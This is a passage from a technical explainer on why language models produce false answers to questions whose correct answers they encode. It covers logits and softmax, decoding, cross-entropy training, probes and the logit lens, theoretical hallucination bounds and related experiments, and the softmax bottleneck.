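# Why language models give false answers to questions whose true answers they encode

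## How a language model turns its final layer into next-word probabilities

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Chat assistants such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT run on these models. They answer most everyday factual questions correctly, but they also produce fluent, plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. A model that gets a birthplace wrong, for example, will usually name another city.

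When a language model gives a false answer, researchers can in many cases recover the correct one from the same model by wording the prompt differently, comparing the scores of several candidate answers, or inspecting the numbers the network computes on its way to an output. In other cases the model never had the fact, perhaps because its training text barely mentioned it. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) ask whether the correct answer is absent from the computation or present but too weak at the last step. That last step is short and consists mostly of multiplication and addition.

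### From text to a final hidden state

Before the network runs, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of entries or more. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* that English tokens mostly coincide with words, while the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers takes 27 tokens. Many names of people and places also take more than one token, which makes factual answers harder to measure.

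The network turns each token into a list of numbers, often a few thousand of them. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, and the list it holds for a given position after a given layer is the hidden state (much of the literature says "residual stream"). In a transformer, the standard design for these models, each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time. Both parts add to the hidden state and leave the old contents in the sum. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the update for layer ℓ as

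$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The final hidden state is therefore the starting list plus everything the layers have added. If a middle layer adds something that favours one answer, a later layer can outweigh or cancel it by adding something that favours another. For the prompt "The capital of Washington State is", the model predicts the next word from the final hidden state at the last token, "is".

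### Logits and softmax

The model first normalises the final hidden state, rescaling its numbers to a standard size. It then compares the result with the unembedding matrix, a table that holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. Each vector is as long as the hidden state. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The sum is the token's logit, its raw score. With $h$ for the normalised state and $W_U[v]$ for the table's vector for token $v$,

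$$z_v = \langle h, W_U[v] \rangle$$

A toy example with three invented numbers per list shows the arithmetic. The cities come from an illustration in *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), and they suit the example because Seattle is by far the best-known city in Washington State, while Olympia is its capital. If the normalised hidden state is (2, 1, −1) and Seattle's vector is (2.0, 1.5, 0.5), Seattle's logit is 4.0 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 5.0. Olympia's vector, (1.5, 1.0, −0.2), gives a logit of 4.2, and Spokane's, (1.0, 0.5, 0.5), gives 2.0.

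Ruscio and Thompson point out that a logit is also the product of two quantities: how far the hidden state extends in the token's direction, and the length of the token's own vector. The length is the same for every prompt. So when two wordings of a question give Olympia different logits, the difference lies entirely in the hidden state. Even a high logit is no guarantee of being picked, since the token still has to beat its rivals. The useful quantity is the selection margin, the right token's logit minus the logit of its strongest rival, and for Olympia that is 4.2 − 5.0 = −0.8. (Whether one table of vectors can express every ranking a model might need is a separate problem.)

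Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The exponentials for the three cities are about 148.4, 66.7 and 7.4. If the vocabulary contained only these cities, the exponentials would sum to 222.5, and dividing each by that sum would give probabilities of 0.667 for Seattle, 0.300 for Olympia and 0.033 for Spokane. In a real model the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the full set of probabilities is called the output distribution.

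Softmax preserves the tokens' ranking. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits. Seattle's logit is 0.8 higher than Olympia's, so Seattle is $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2, times as probable, and adding ten to every logit would not change that ratio.

### Picking a token

A decoding rule then picks a token from the output distribution. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token, which here is Seattle. The text would be the same if Olympia's probability were 0.001 instead of 0.300, so a reader who sees only the output cannot tell whether the model came close to the correct answer or had no information about it.

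Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Olympia would then turn up in about 30 percent of draws, and ten independent draws would include it at least once about 97 percent of the time. Jurafsky and Martin explain that most systems use some form of sampling because greedy decoding tends to produce generic, repetitive text. But plain sampling sometimes picks an improbable token that spoils the sentence, because the vocabulary contains so many improbable tokens that their small probabilities add up.

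The usual compromise is to divide every logit by a number τ, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and one above 1 spreads it more evenly. Temperature has the following effect on the invented logits:

| City | Logit | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 5.0 | 0.830 | 0.667 | 0.528 |
| Olympia | 4.2 | 0.168 | 0.300 | 0.354 |
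| Spokane | 2.0 | 0.002 | 0.033 | 0.118 |

Temperature divides all the logits by the same positive number, which cannot change their order, so no temperature makes Olympia the most likely answer. A higher temperature makes Olympia somewhat more likely, but it raises Spokane's probability by a much larger factor. Correcting the answer reliably requires changing the logits themselves, through a different prompt, different weights or an intervention in the hidden state.

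### The probability of a whole answer

Once the model has emitted a token, the token joins the text and the whole computation runs again. For the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives a high probability to "Charles" and then, with "Charles" now in the context, a high probability to "Darwin". The probability of a complete answer $a$ to a question $q$ is the product of these steps:

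$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1})$$

Greedy decoding can therefore miss the most probable answer. Suppose a model is asked who wrote a Victorian novel, and it assigns 0.55 to "Charles" and 0.45 to "Thomas" as the first token. After "Charles", it assigns 0.5 to "Dickens" and 0.4 to "Kingsley". After "Thomas", it assigns 0.95 to "Hardy". Greedy decoding produces Charles Dickens, whose total probability is 0.275, although Thomas Hardy has about 0.43.

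Greedy decoding's failure to find the most probable answer seems to account for only a small share of factual errors. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) sampled 1,000 answers from three open models to each of about 1,700 factual questions. Picking the sampled answer with the highest total probability gave 22.3 percent correct on average, against 21.2 percent for greedy decoding. The answers were short, usually a single name, which left little room for a bad first token to lead greedy decoding to a worse answer.

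The probability a model assigns to an answer is an imperfect measure of what it has stored, because that probability also depends on the answer's length and wording. Each extra token multiplies the total by another probability below 1, so long answers look improbable. A common correction takes the $n$-th root of the product, where $n$ is the number of tokens, and this can change which answer ranks first. Correct answers can also be worded in several ways. "NYC" and "New York City" name the same place, but they are different strings of tokens and split the probability between them. Some researchers, including Ruscio and Thompson, avoid these problems by looking only at the first token of the answer. However, a correct first token can still lead to a wrong answer. When Ruscio and Thompson intervened to make the right first token the most probable, most of the full answers remained wrong.

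### Frequency, probability and truth

A statement can be common in text, probable under the model, or true without being either of the other two. These three properties are easy to confuse.

Suppose the words "The capital of Washington State is" occur fifty times in a training corpus, followed by "Olympia" in 45 cases and "Seattle" in five. The empirical next-token distribution, meaning the share of times each token follows that context, is then 0.9 for Olympia and 0.1 for Seattle. The model's output distribution in the running example gives Olympia 0.300. Training pushes the model's distribution toward the empirical one using a loss called cross-entropy, which penalises low probability on the token that actually came next, but the fit is never exact. The model also has to produce a distribution for the enormous number of contexts that never occur in the corpus, which it can only do by carrying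 over patterns from other text.

Neither calculation takes into account whether an answer is true. If Washington's legislature moved the state capital to Spokane tomorrow, the correct answer would change, but the corpus counts and the model's probabilities would not. A probability of 0.667 for Seattle is therefore an estimate of how likely that word is to come next in text. It might also indicate how accurate the model is on such questions, but someone would have to check that separately.

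### Three tests of an encoded fact

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) observe in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that researchers have defined "encoding" in several ways. The choice of definition matters because a claim that a model encodes a fact cannot be checked without a procedure for testing it. Most of the evidence comes from three procedures.

The first is completion in the original context, which Calderon and colleagues use. They take a fact from a Wikipedia article and prompt the model with the article's text up to the point just before the answer, typically about a hundred words. A second version replaces the passage's last sentence with a direct question, because a model trained for conversation may continue an unfinished sentence in another legitimate way. The model responds eight times to each version. If more than half of the gradable responses to either version are correct,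 the fact counts as encoded. The researchers switch off step-by-step reasoning for this test so the model has less opportunity to work out the answer from other facts. Some lucky guesses presumably still count, though the researchers try to select facts that the passage does not give away.

The second procedure ranks candidate answers. Gekhman and colleagues pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and compute the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, which they call K. With the invented Washington probabilities, Olympia scores higher than Spokane but lower than Seattle, so K is 1/2. The score can be the answer's probability, with or without the correction for length, or the probability the model assigns to the token "True" when shown the answer and asked whether it is correct. A right answer can raise K even if the model would rarely produce it unprompted.

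The third is to decode the answer from hidden states, usually with a probe or the logit lens. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states labelled with some property, such as whether the answer just given is correct. Gekhman and colleagues use a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is right. Training the probe leaves the language model unchanged. Because researchers choose the labels in advance, a probe can detect only the property it was trained on, and its results may not reflect how the model does its own task, according to teaching material from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group. The probe may also have learned the property from its training examples instead of finding it in the model. One check is to train a second probe on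 randomised labels and see whether it does nearly as well.

The logit lens needs no labels or training. It takes the hidden state after some earlier layer and applies the model's own final normalisation, unembedding matrix and softmax to it, as if the remaining layers did not exist. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula, which is the ordinary output calculation with $h_\ell$ in place of the final state:

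$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_\ell))$$

Here LN is the normalisation, and $p_\ell$ is the early-exit distribution at layer ℓ. If the lens gave logits of 4.0 for Seattle, 4.5 for Olympia and 2.0 for Spokane two thirds of the way up the stack, the early-exit probabilities would be 0.359, 0.592 and 0.049. Olympia would lead at that depth, and the later layers would reverse the order. By contrast, in the illustration in Chuang and colleagues, Seattle is probable at every layer and Olympia gains in the upper ones. In both cases, the hidden states contain support for Olympia that a greedy answer of "Seattle" does not show.

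If the logit lens finds nothing interpretable in an early layer, that is only weak evidence that the information is missing, because the layer may hold it in directions that do not line up with the unembedding vectors. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens yields nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an older open model, but a version with a trained correction at each layer does. Lombardo and colleagues report a similar gap in two models with 32 billion parameters. After the first layer, their trained lens gives the top rank to the token the model will eventually favour at about 20 percent of positions, while the logit lens finds almost nothing. This result concerns the model's eventual output, which may or may not be true.

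### How one fact can pass and fail

Gekhman and colleagues give an example from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They asked the model which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The reference answer is Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table shows how four scoring methods rated six candidate answers, the first two of which are correct.

| Answer | Probability | Length-corrected probability | Probability of "True" | Probe |
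|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Output probability ranks the answers badly, and the model did not produce "Volvo Buses" once in 1,000 samples. Correcting for length makes the ranking slightly worse, because it moves the longer "BMW Group" just above "Volvo". Asking the model to judge each candidate helps, but leaves "Volvo Buses" tied with "BMW Group". Only the probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones. Gekhman and colleagues use the term "hidden knowledge" for cases like this, where a score computed from hidden states ranks answers better than any score computed from output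 probabilities.

However, the probe scores all six answers below 0.5, so as a yes-or-no classifier it would reject them all, including the right ones. It passes because the test only compares the order of the scores, and the margin between "Volvo" at 0.080 and "BMW Group" at 0.065 is small. One hand-picked example also doesn't show how common such cases are.

Tests can disagree in other ways too. A passage about Volvo's bus division might be enough for the model to complete the name correctly, while the BMW engine still ranks first when the question appears alone. A ranking test supplies the right answer as a candidate, so the model doesn't have to produce it. And a trained probe may recover a fact that the logit lens misses at the same layer. Ruscio and Thompson stopped asking what a model "knows" because tests of recognition disagreed so seriously. They report only whether a named method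 can decode the first token of the answer, and whether that token then ranks first.

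## What training on text rewards: mathematical results and corpus counts

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, in a stage called pretraining. At every position in the text, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training software adjusts the network's weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable.

### The loss and its gradient

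At a single position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is zero if that probability was 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Cross-entropy is the average of this loss over the corpus.

One context can occur many times with different continuations. Let $q(v)$ be token $v$'s share in the empirical next-token distribution, and let $p(v)$ be the model's probability. The average loss for the context is

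$$L = -\sum_v q(v)\log p(v)$$

Under softmax, $\log p(v)$ equals the logit $z_v$ minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials. Because the shares $q(v)$ add up to one, the loss becomes

$$L = \log\sum_u e^{z_u} - \sum_v q(v)\,z_v$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $z_v$ is the softmax probability $p(v)$, and the derivative of the second sum is $q(v)$. The gradient is therefore the predicted probability minus the observed frequency:

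$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = p(v) - q(v)$$

Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its gradient. A token's logit falls if the model gives the token more probability than its share in the text, and rises if the model gives it less. The gradient vanishes when the two are equal. Writing the loss another way shows that this point is the minimum:

$$L = -\sum_v q(v)\log q(v) + \sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

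The first sum is the entropy of the continuations, which depends only on the text. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. So a model that could assign any distribution to any context would minimise its loss by matching the empirical next-token distribution (or coming arbitrarily close, since softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero).

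### When the best fit is a false answer

Suppose the phrase "Washington State's capital city," occurs ten times in a corpus. Seven of the writers thought the capital was Seattle, and three knew it was Olympia. The table shows the average loss for four possible models in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Probability of Seattle | Probability of Olympia | Average loss | Gradient on Olympia's logit |
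|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | +0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 | −0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.23 | +0.69 |

The last model gets the capital right, but its loss is more than five times the minimum. Further training on these ten passages would lower its logit for Olympia.

The model in the first row has the lowest loss. Under greedy decoding it would name Seattle every time, although only 70 percent of the writers made that error. If seven of the ten writers had been right, greedy decoding would instead have improved accuracy by removing the other three's mistake.

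In the earlier example, Olympia followed a different phrase, "The capital of Washington State is", in 45 of 50 cases. One corpus could easily contain both phrases, and a model that matched both sets of counts would complete that phrase with Olympia and the other with Seattle. By the completion test, the model encodes the fact, yet it gives a false answer to the wording that Seattle completes, even though training worked as designed. In a real network, the two contexts share weights, so training on one phrase also changes the predictions for the other, and it's hard to say in advance which city the model would favor.

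Real corpora contain many mistakes, which language models can copy. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) list these copied errors as one cause of false output, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out". They consider the point self-evident and do not analyze it formally. They also note that later training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

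### How closely real models match the counts

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) measured how close trained models come to the theoretical minimum. It used models from Pythia, an open family ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and counts from the Pile, the corpus they were trained on. For each context, Izzo computed the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the empirical one. This is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so 0 means the distributions are identical and 1 means they don't overlap. In the Washington example, the model that gives Olympia a probability of 99 percent is at a distance of 0.69 from the text.

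Izzo sampled about 84,000 contexts from bins of different lengths (1 to 64 tokens) and different frequencies. A purely random sample would have been nearly useless, because almost any string of 20 or more tokens occurs only once even in a huge corpus. The percentages describe this stratified sample and would be different for ordinary text.

On 20 percent of the sample, agreement was almost perfect, with a distance of 0.0056 or less. Many of these contexts are templates and standard pieces of code that often recur with the same continuation. One of them, a full stop followed by a blank line and "A:", occurs 7.2 million times. Agreement generally improved with model size and more training.

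The deviations also had a long tail. In the worst-fitting tenth of contexts, the median context occurred only twice. When a context occurs once or twice, the empirical distribution puts all its weight on the one or two words that followed, and the model probably shouldn't match it. For example, "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurs once in the Pile. The 12-billion-parameter model spread its probability over many possible next words, so its distance from the empirical distribution was close to 1. Izzo attributes most of the tail to this noise in the counts. Where the models deviated most, they tended to be very uncertain and seldom made a confident wrong prediction.

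The models also fit some frequent contexts poorly, which is harder to explain. A fragment of Java code that breaks off just before a variable's name occurs 14,151 times, enough to estimate the distribution of names reasonably well, yet the distance was 0.79. Among contexts with at least 10,000 occurrences, those with more varied continuations had much larger distances (a rank correlation of 0.81 for the largest model). The models fit longer contexts better. Random variation between training runs doesn't explain the gap in the larger models, since two runs of the same model differed less from each other than from the counts. The size of the output layer doesn't seem to explain it either, because Izzo could fit the sampled counts far more closely with an output table of comparable width.

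The empirical distribution is therefore a good description of what training aims for, but trained models match it unevenly. Izzo did not separate factual contexts from the rest, so the results can't show how often a popular mistake in the Pile becomes a model's answer. The two largest Pythia models also started training from incorrectly set initial weights, and all the Pythia models are small by current standards.

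A more basic limit is that the comparison only works for contexts that occur in the corpus, which excludes most questions people type. Izzo found signs that models apply patterns from other text even to rare strings in the corpus. The models assigned a fair amount of probability to the correct continuations of error logs and numbered lists that they had almost certainly not memorised, but a stranger's birthday follows no such pattern.

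### Facts with no pattern behind them

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish systematic facts, which follow from rules, from arbitrary facts, which a model can only learn one at a time. It is a systematic fact that 17 is less than 252,395. Their example of an arbitrary fact is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. A model that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" works well in a phone keyboard. If the same model writes such sentences from scratch, it will describe plausible lunches, nearly all of which never happened.

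Their theorem puts a lower limit on how often this happens, in a setting designed to favor the model. Every training document is true and states at most one fact. The documents are independent draws from a fixed source, and the model generates text without a prompt. False statements vastly outnumber true ones. Finally, the theorem assumes regularity, which means that the training data give no reason to think any unseen statement is more likely than another.

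The argument starts with facts that the source sometimes states but that are missing from the training sample. Their total probability is called the missing mass. It can't be observed directly, but the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, approximates it by the fraction of the sample made up of facts that appear exactly once. If facts seen once make up a fifth of the sample, then unseen facts should make up about a fifth of any further text from the source.

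Next comes calibration. Group all statements by the probability the model gives them. The model is calibrated if, within each group, the source's average probability equals the model's. A calibrated model therefore gives unseen statements, taken together, roughly the probability that the source gives them. Under regularity the model can't tell which of the unseen statements are true, and almost all of them are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

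$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\geq\; \widehat{MF} - \text{Mis} - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $\widehat{MF}$ is the fraction of facts seen exactly once, and Mis is the miscalibration, the distance between the model's distribution and the nearest equivalent that satisfies the calibration condition for its groups. The third term is small when false statements far outnumber true ones, because $e^{-s}$ is an upper limit on the ratio of true statements to false ones. The last term accounts for sampling error in the estimate and shrinks as the number of documents $n$ grows. With a million documents, 20 percent of facts seen exactly once, a miscalibration of 0.02, a million false statements for every true one and $\delta$ = 0.01, the bound is 0.20 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.0062, or about 17 percent.

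Kalai and Vempala also show that the limit can't be much higher. They describe a simple algorithm that memorises every fact in its training data. It usually repeats one of these facts, but with a probability equal to the fraction of facts seen once, it picks an unseen statement at random. The algorithm is almost perfectly calibrated, and its rate of false statements is no higher than that fraction. All its false statements concern facts missing from its training data.

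The theorem gives no reason to expect errors on facts that usually appear more than once. Kalai and Vempala note that references to books and articles tend to appear on several web pages, and suggest that invented citations may have another cause, such as the network's limited capacity.

### From judging statements to generating them

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues extends the result to prompts and to answers such as "I don't know", and derives it from an easier problem. Suppose a test consists half of valid text drawn from the training distribution and half of plausible errors chosen uniformly at random. The task, which they call Is-It-Valid, is to tell them apart. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test: accept a string if the model's probability for it is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and reject it otherwise. If $|V|$ is the number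 of valid strings, then

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{IIV}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The left side is the rate at which the model generates errors, and $\text{err}_{\text{IIV}}$ is the classifier's error rate on the test. Here $\delta$ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted strings and their total probability under the training distribution. Earlier, $\delta$ stood for a failure probability.

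The proof bounds the classifier's two kinds of mistake, accepting errors and rejecting valid text. Each accepted error has a model probability above $1/|E|$, so the fraction of errors accepted can't exceed the total probability that the model gives to those accepted errors. The fraction of valid text rejected differs by at most $\delta$ from the probability that the model gives to all rejected strings. Part of that probability belongs to errors, and the rest is spread over valid strings with at most $1/|E|$ each, so it totals at most $|V|/|E|$. Errors and valid text each make up half the test, so the misclassification rate is the average of the two fractions, which explains the factor of 2.

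Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If we multiply the probability of every accepted string by $s$ and rescale all probabilities to sum to 1, the derivative of the cross-entropy at $s = 1$ is the model's probability for the accepted strings minus their observed frequency, the same difference as in the gradient for a single logit. If this derivative isn't zero, some small rescaling would lower the loss, and training can usually find it. In line with this, OpenAI found that the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning.

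Birthdays provide a simple check on the formula. Suppose the model has no information about someone's birthday. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the model spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates, each gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects everything and misclassifies the valid half of the test. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or 99.5 percent, and the actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7 percent.

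Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

For a whole population of such facts, the bound depends on the singleton rate, the fraction of training examples whose prompt appears exactly once with an actual answer. With probability at least 99 percent, the error rate is at least

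$$\text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where sr is the singleton rate, $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to prompt $c$, and $N$ is the number of training examples. Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once in pretraining, a base model should get at least 20 percent of them wrong. The correction terms matter, though. With a hundred million examples and perfect calibration the guaranteed rate is about 18 percent, and with one million it is under 8 percent.

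The theorem uses the number of facts the model saw only once in training to estimate how many facts it never saw, and those unseen facts produce the errors. The theorem does not claim that models forget facts they have seen only once.

The classification argument also covers models that are bad at a task. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". R1, a model from the same company that writes out its reasoning, could spell the word letter by letter and count correctly. Kalai and colleagues infer that the errors came mostly from the model rather than the training data. Here the theorem adds little to the observation that a model will generate errors if its probabilities poorly distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

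These results don't make false answers inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates. But such a program isn't calibrated to ordinary text, and pretraining wouldn't produce it. Later training can move a model away from calibration, though Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that grading by accuracy alone rewards guessing at that stage.

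### Experiments on facts seen once

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tests the theorem by controlling how often each fact appears in training. The first tests used bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it, trained on film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. Miscalibration also rose, so the share of false records can be far below the share of facts seen once without contradicting the theorem.

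Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four older language models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. Again, models made fewer false statements when fewer facts appeared only once in the training set. They also made some models deliberately miscalibrated by repeating a small part of the training data. In the smaller T5, repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by roughly 40 percent when about 28 percent of facts appeared only once. This is consistent with the bound, because the minimum error rate it guarantees falls as miscalibration rises.

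Late repetition increased false statements in both GPT-2 models, while early repetition reduced them by 8 to 10 percent. Although GPT-2 has the same basic design as today's chat models, the 40 percent figure may not carry over to them. Repetition also favours the repeated facts, so a model might start producing them where they don't belong.

Miao and Kearns measured the share of a model's statements that were false when it wrote freely and, separately, its error rate when given a prompt such as a name followed by "birthday is". After the late repetition in the smaller T5, free writing became much more accurate while prompted recall stayed about the same. A model's rate of fabrication in free writing is therefore an unreliable guide to how many facts it can supply when prompted.

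### Replies to the bound

If calibration leads to false statements, giving it up might seem like a way out. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that it isn't, at least under the assumptions of sparse truths and regularity. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements outside its training data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate multiplied by

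$$1 - \frac{K}{\delta\,|U|}$$

where $K$ is the maximum number of true statements and $|U|$ is the number of unseen ones. With 1,000 truths, a million unseen statements and $\delta$ = 0.05, at least 98 percent of what the model says beyond its training data is false. A model that spreads its probability widely hits mostly falsehoods because there are so many of them, and a model that bets on a few statements has no basis for choosing the right ones. In this framework only a model that never goes beyond its training data avoids false statements altogether.

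Das and Srivastava acknowledge that they define "true" narrowly. In their framework, a fact is any statement that the source has some chance of producing. For a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, a correct statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain counts as a hallucination. In their experiment, they trained simple word-sequence models on customer reviews and asked human and AI judges whether each generated text could pass as a review, which is not a direct test of factual accuracy. The share of texts judged not to be reviews closely tracked the share of new text.

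*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) challenges the regularity assumption. If all unseen statements were equally likely to be true, a model could almost never state a new truth, and scientific discovery by language models would be practically impossible. The paper replaces the assumption with a "frontier" of candidate statements that the training data make plausible but do not settle. A model that draws from the frontier produces, on average, one discovery for every falsehood if each candidate has a 50 percent chance of being true, and nine if the chance is 90 percent.

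They trained models from two open families to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. A proposal counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result that came after the model's training. Models made more discoveries when their training sets contained more facts that appeared only once. This statistic, which predicts fabrication in Kalai and Vempala's setting, therefore also predicts correct new statements in fields where one fact gives information about another. How well the original bound applies to a kind of question depends largely on how arbitrary the answers are, so it applies well to birthdays but rather badly to chemistry.

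### Missing facts and unused facts

The results on arbitrary facts explain why a model guesses when its training data could not have taught it the answer. If the corpus never mentions someone's birthday, no probe or rewording will recover it, except by luck. These results do not by themselves explain why a model names the wrong company when the right one can be read from its hidden states. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason why a model must err on facts that appear repeatedly in its training data.

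The Is-It-Valid result applies to any base model, but it is the same whether a fact is missing from the network or present and unused. Its classifier uses only output probabilities, so in the Volvo example it would reject "Volvo Buses", the correct answer that the probe ranked first. The inequality still holds, but it only relates one property of the outputs to another.

A model can lower its cross-entropy loss by giving a popular mistake after one wording even though it completes another wording correctly, as the two phrases about Washington's capital showed. Kalai and Vempala make a similar point about research showing that models contain signals of their own hallucinations. They argue that even an ideally intelligent model would hallucinate if its goal were to predict text. The loss is also computed one context at a time, so a model can lower it by learning to complete a sentence in an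 encyclopedia article without learning to give the same fact when someone asks a direct question.

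## Whether the output layer is too small to express the right answer

The proof that a model minimises its loss by matching the empirical next-token distribution assumed that the model could assign any distribution to any context. Real models can't, because the output layer computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary from a hidden state whose dimension is often ten or more times smaller than the vocabulary. A model might therefore give a false answer because its output layer can't express the right one, even though the network computed it. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) named this limit and stated it formally.

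### Why some distributions are out of reach

Let $D$ be the length of the hidden state and $V$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Take $N$ contexts and stack their final hidden states as the rows of a matrix $H$. All the logits then come from one multiplication:

$$L = H\,W_U^{\top}$$

$L$ has $N$ rows and $V$ columns, but every row is a weighted sum of the same $D$ lists of numbers, the columns of the unembedding matrix. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row can be built by scaling and adding the others, so the rank of $L$ is at most $D$. When softmax turns logits into log-probabilities, it subtracts the same number from every entry in a row, which can raise the rank by at most one. Yang and colleagues conclude that if the matrix of true log-probabilities has rank greater than $D+1$, the model must get the distribution wrong in at least one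 context, however good the rest of the network is.

Because of this limit, the model cannot set every token's logit independently. Chang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word*, give the example of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", whose vectors nearly form a parallelogram. If the parallelogram were exact, the logits of "king" and "woman" would have the same sum as those of "queen" and "man" in every context. Suppose a story about a king and a woman reaches a point where either might speak next, and the right probabilities are 45 percent each for "king" and "woman" and 5 percent each for "queen" and "man". The model cannot raise the sum of the first pair's logits without raising the second pair's equally, so the distribution with the lowest cross-entropy it can produce gives all four words 25 percent.

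The output layer's size becomes a problem when two or more unrelated words are good continuations. A factual question usually has one right answer, and ranking a single token first is much easier than ranking several unrelated ones at the top.

### One dimension and two

The smallest case has $D = 1$, so the hidden state is a single number $h$. Give three tokens the weights −1, 0 and 1. Their logits are $-h$, 0 and $h$, which lead to these probabilities:

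| Hidden state $h$ | Token A (−1) | Token B (0) | Token C (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.047 | 0.950 |

Token B can tie for the highest score at $h = 0$, but it never scores higher than every other token. If B were the right answer, greedy decoding could not reliably produce it, whatever the rest of the network computed.

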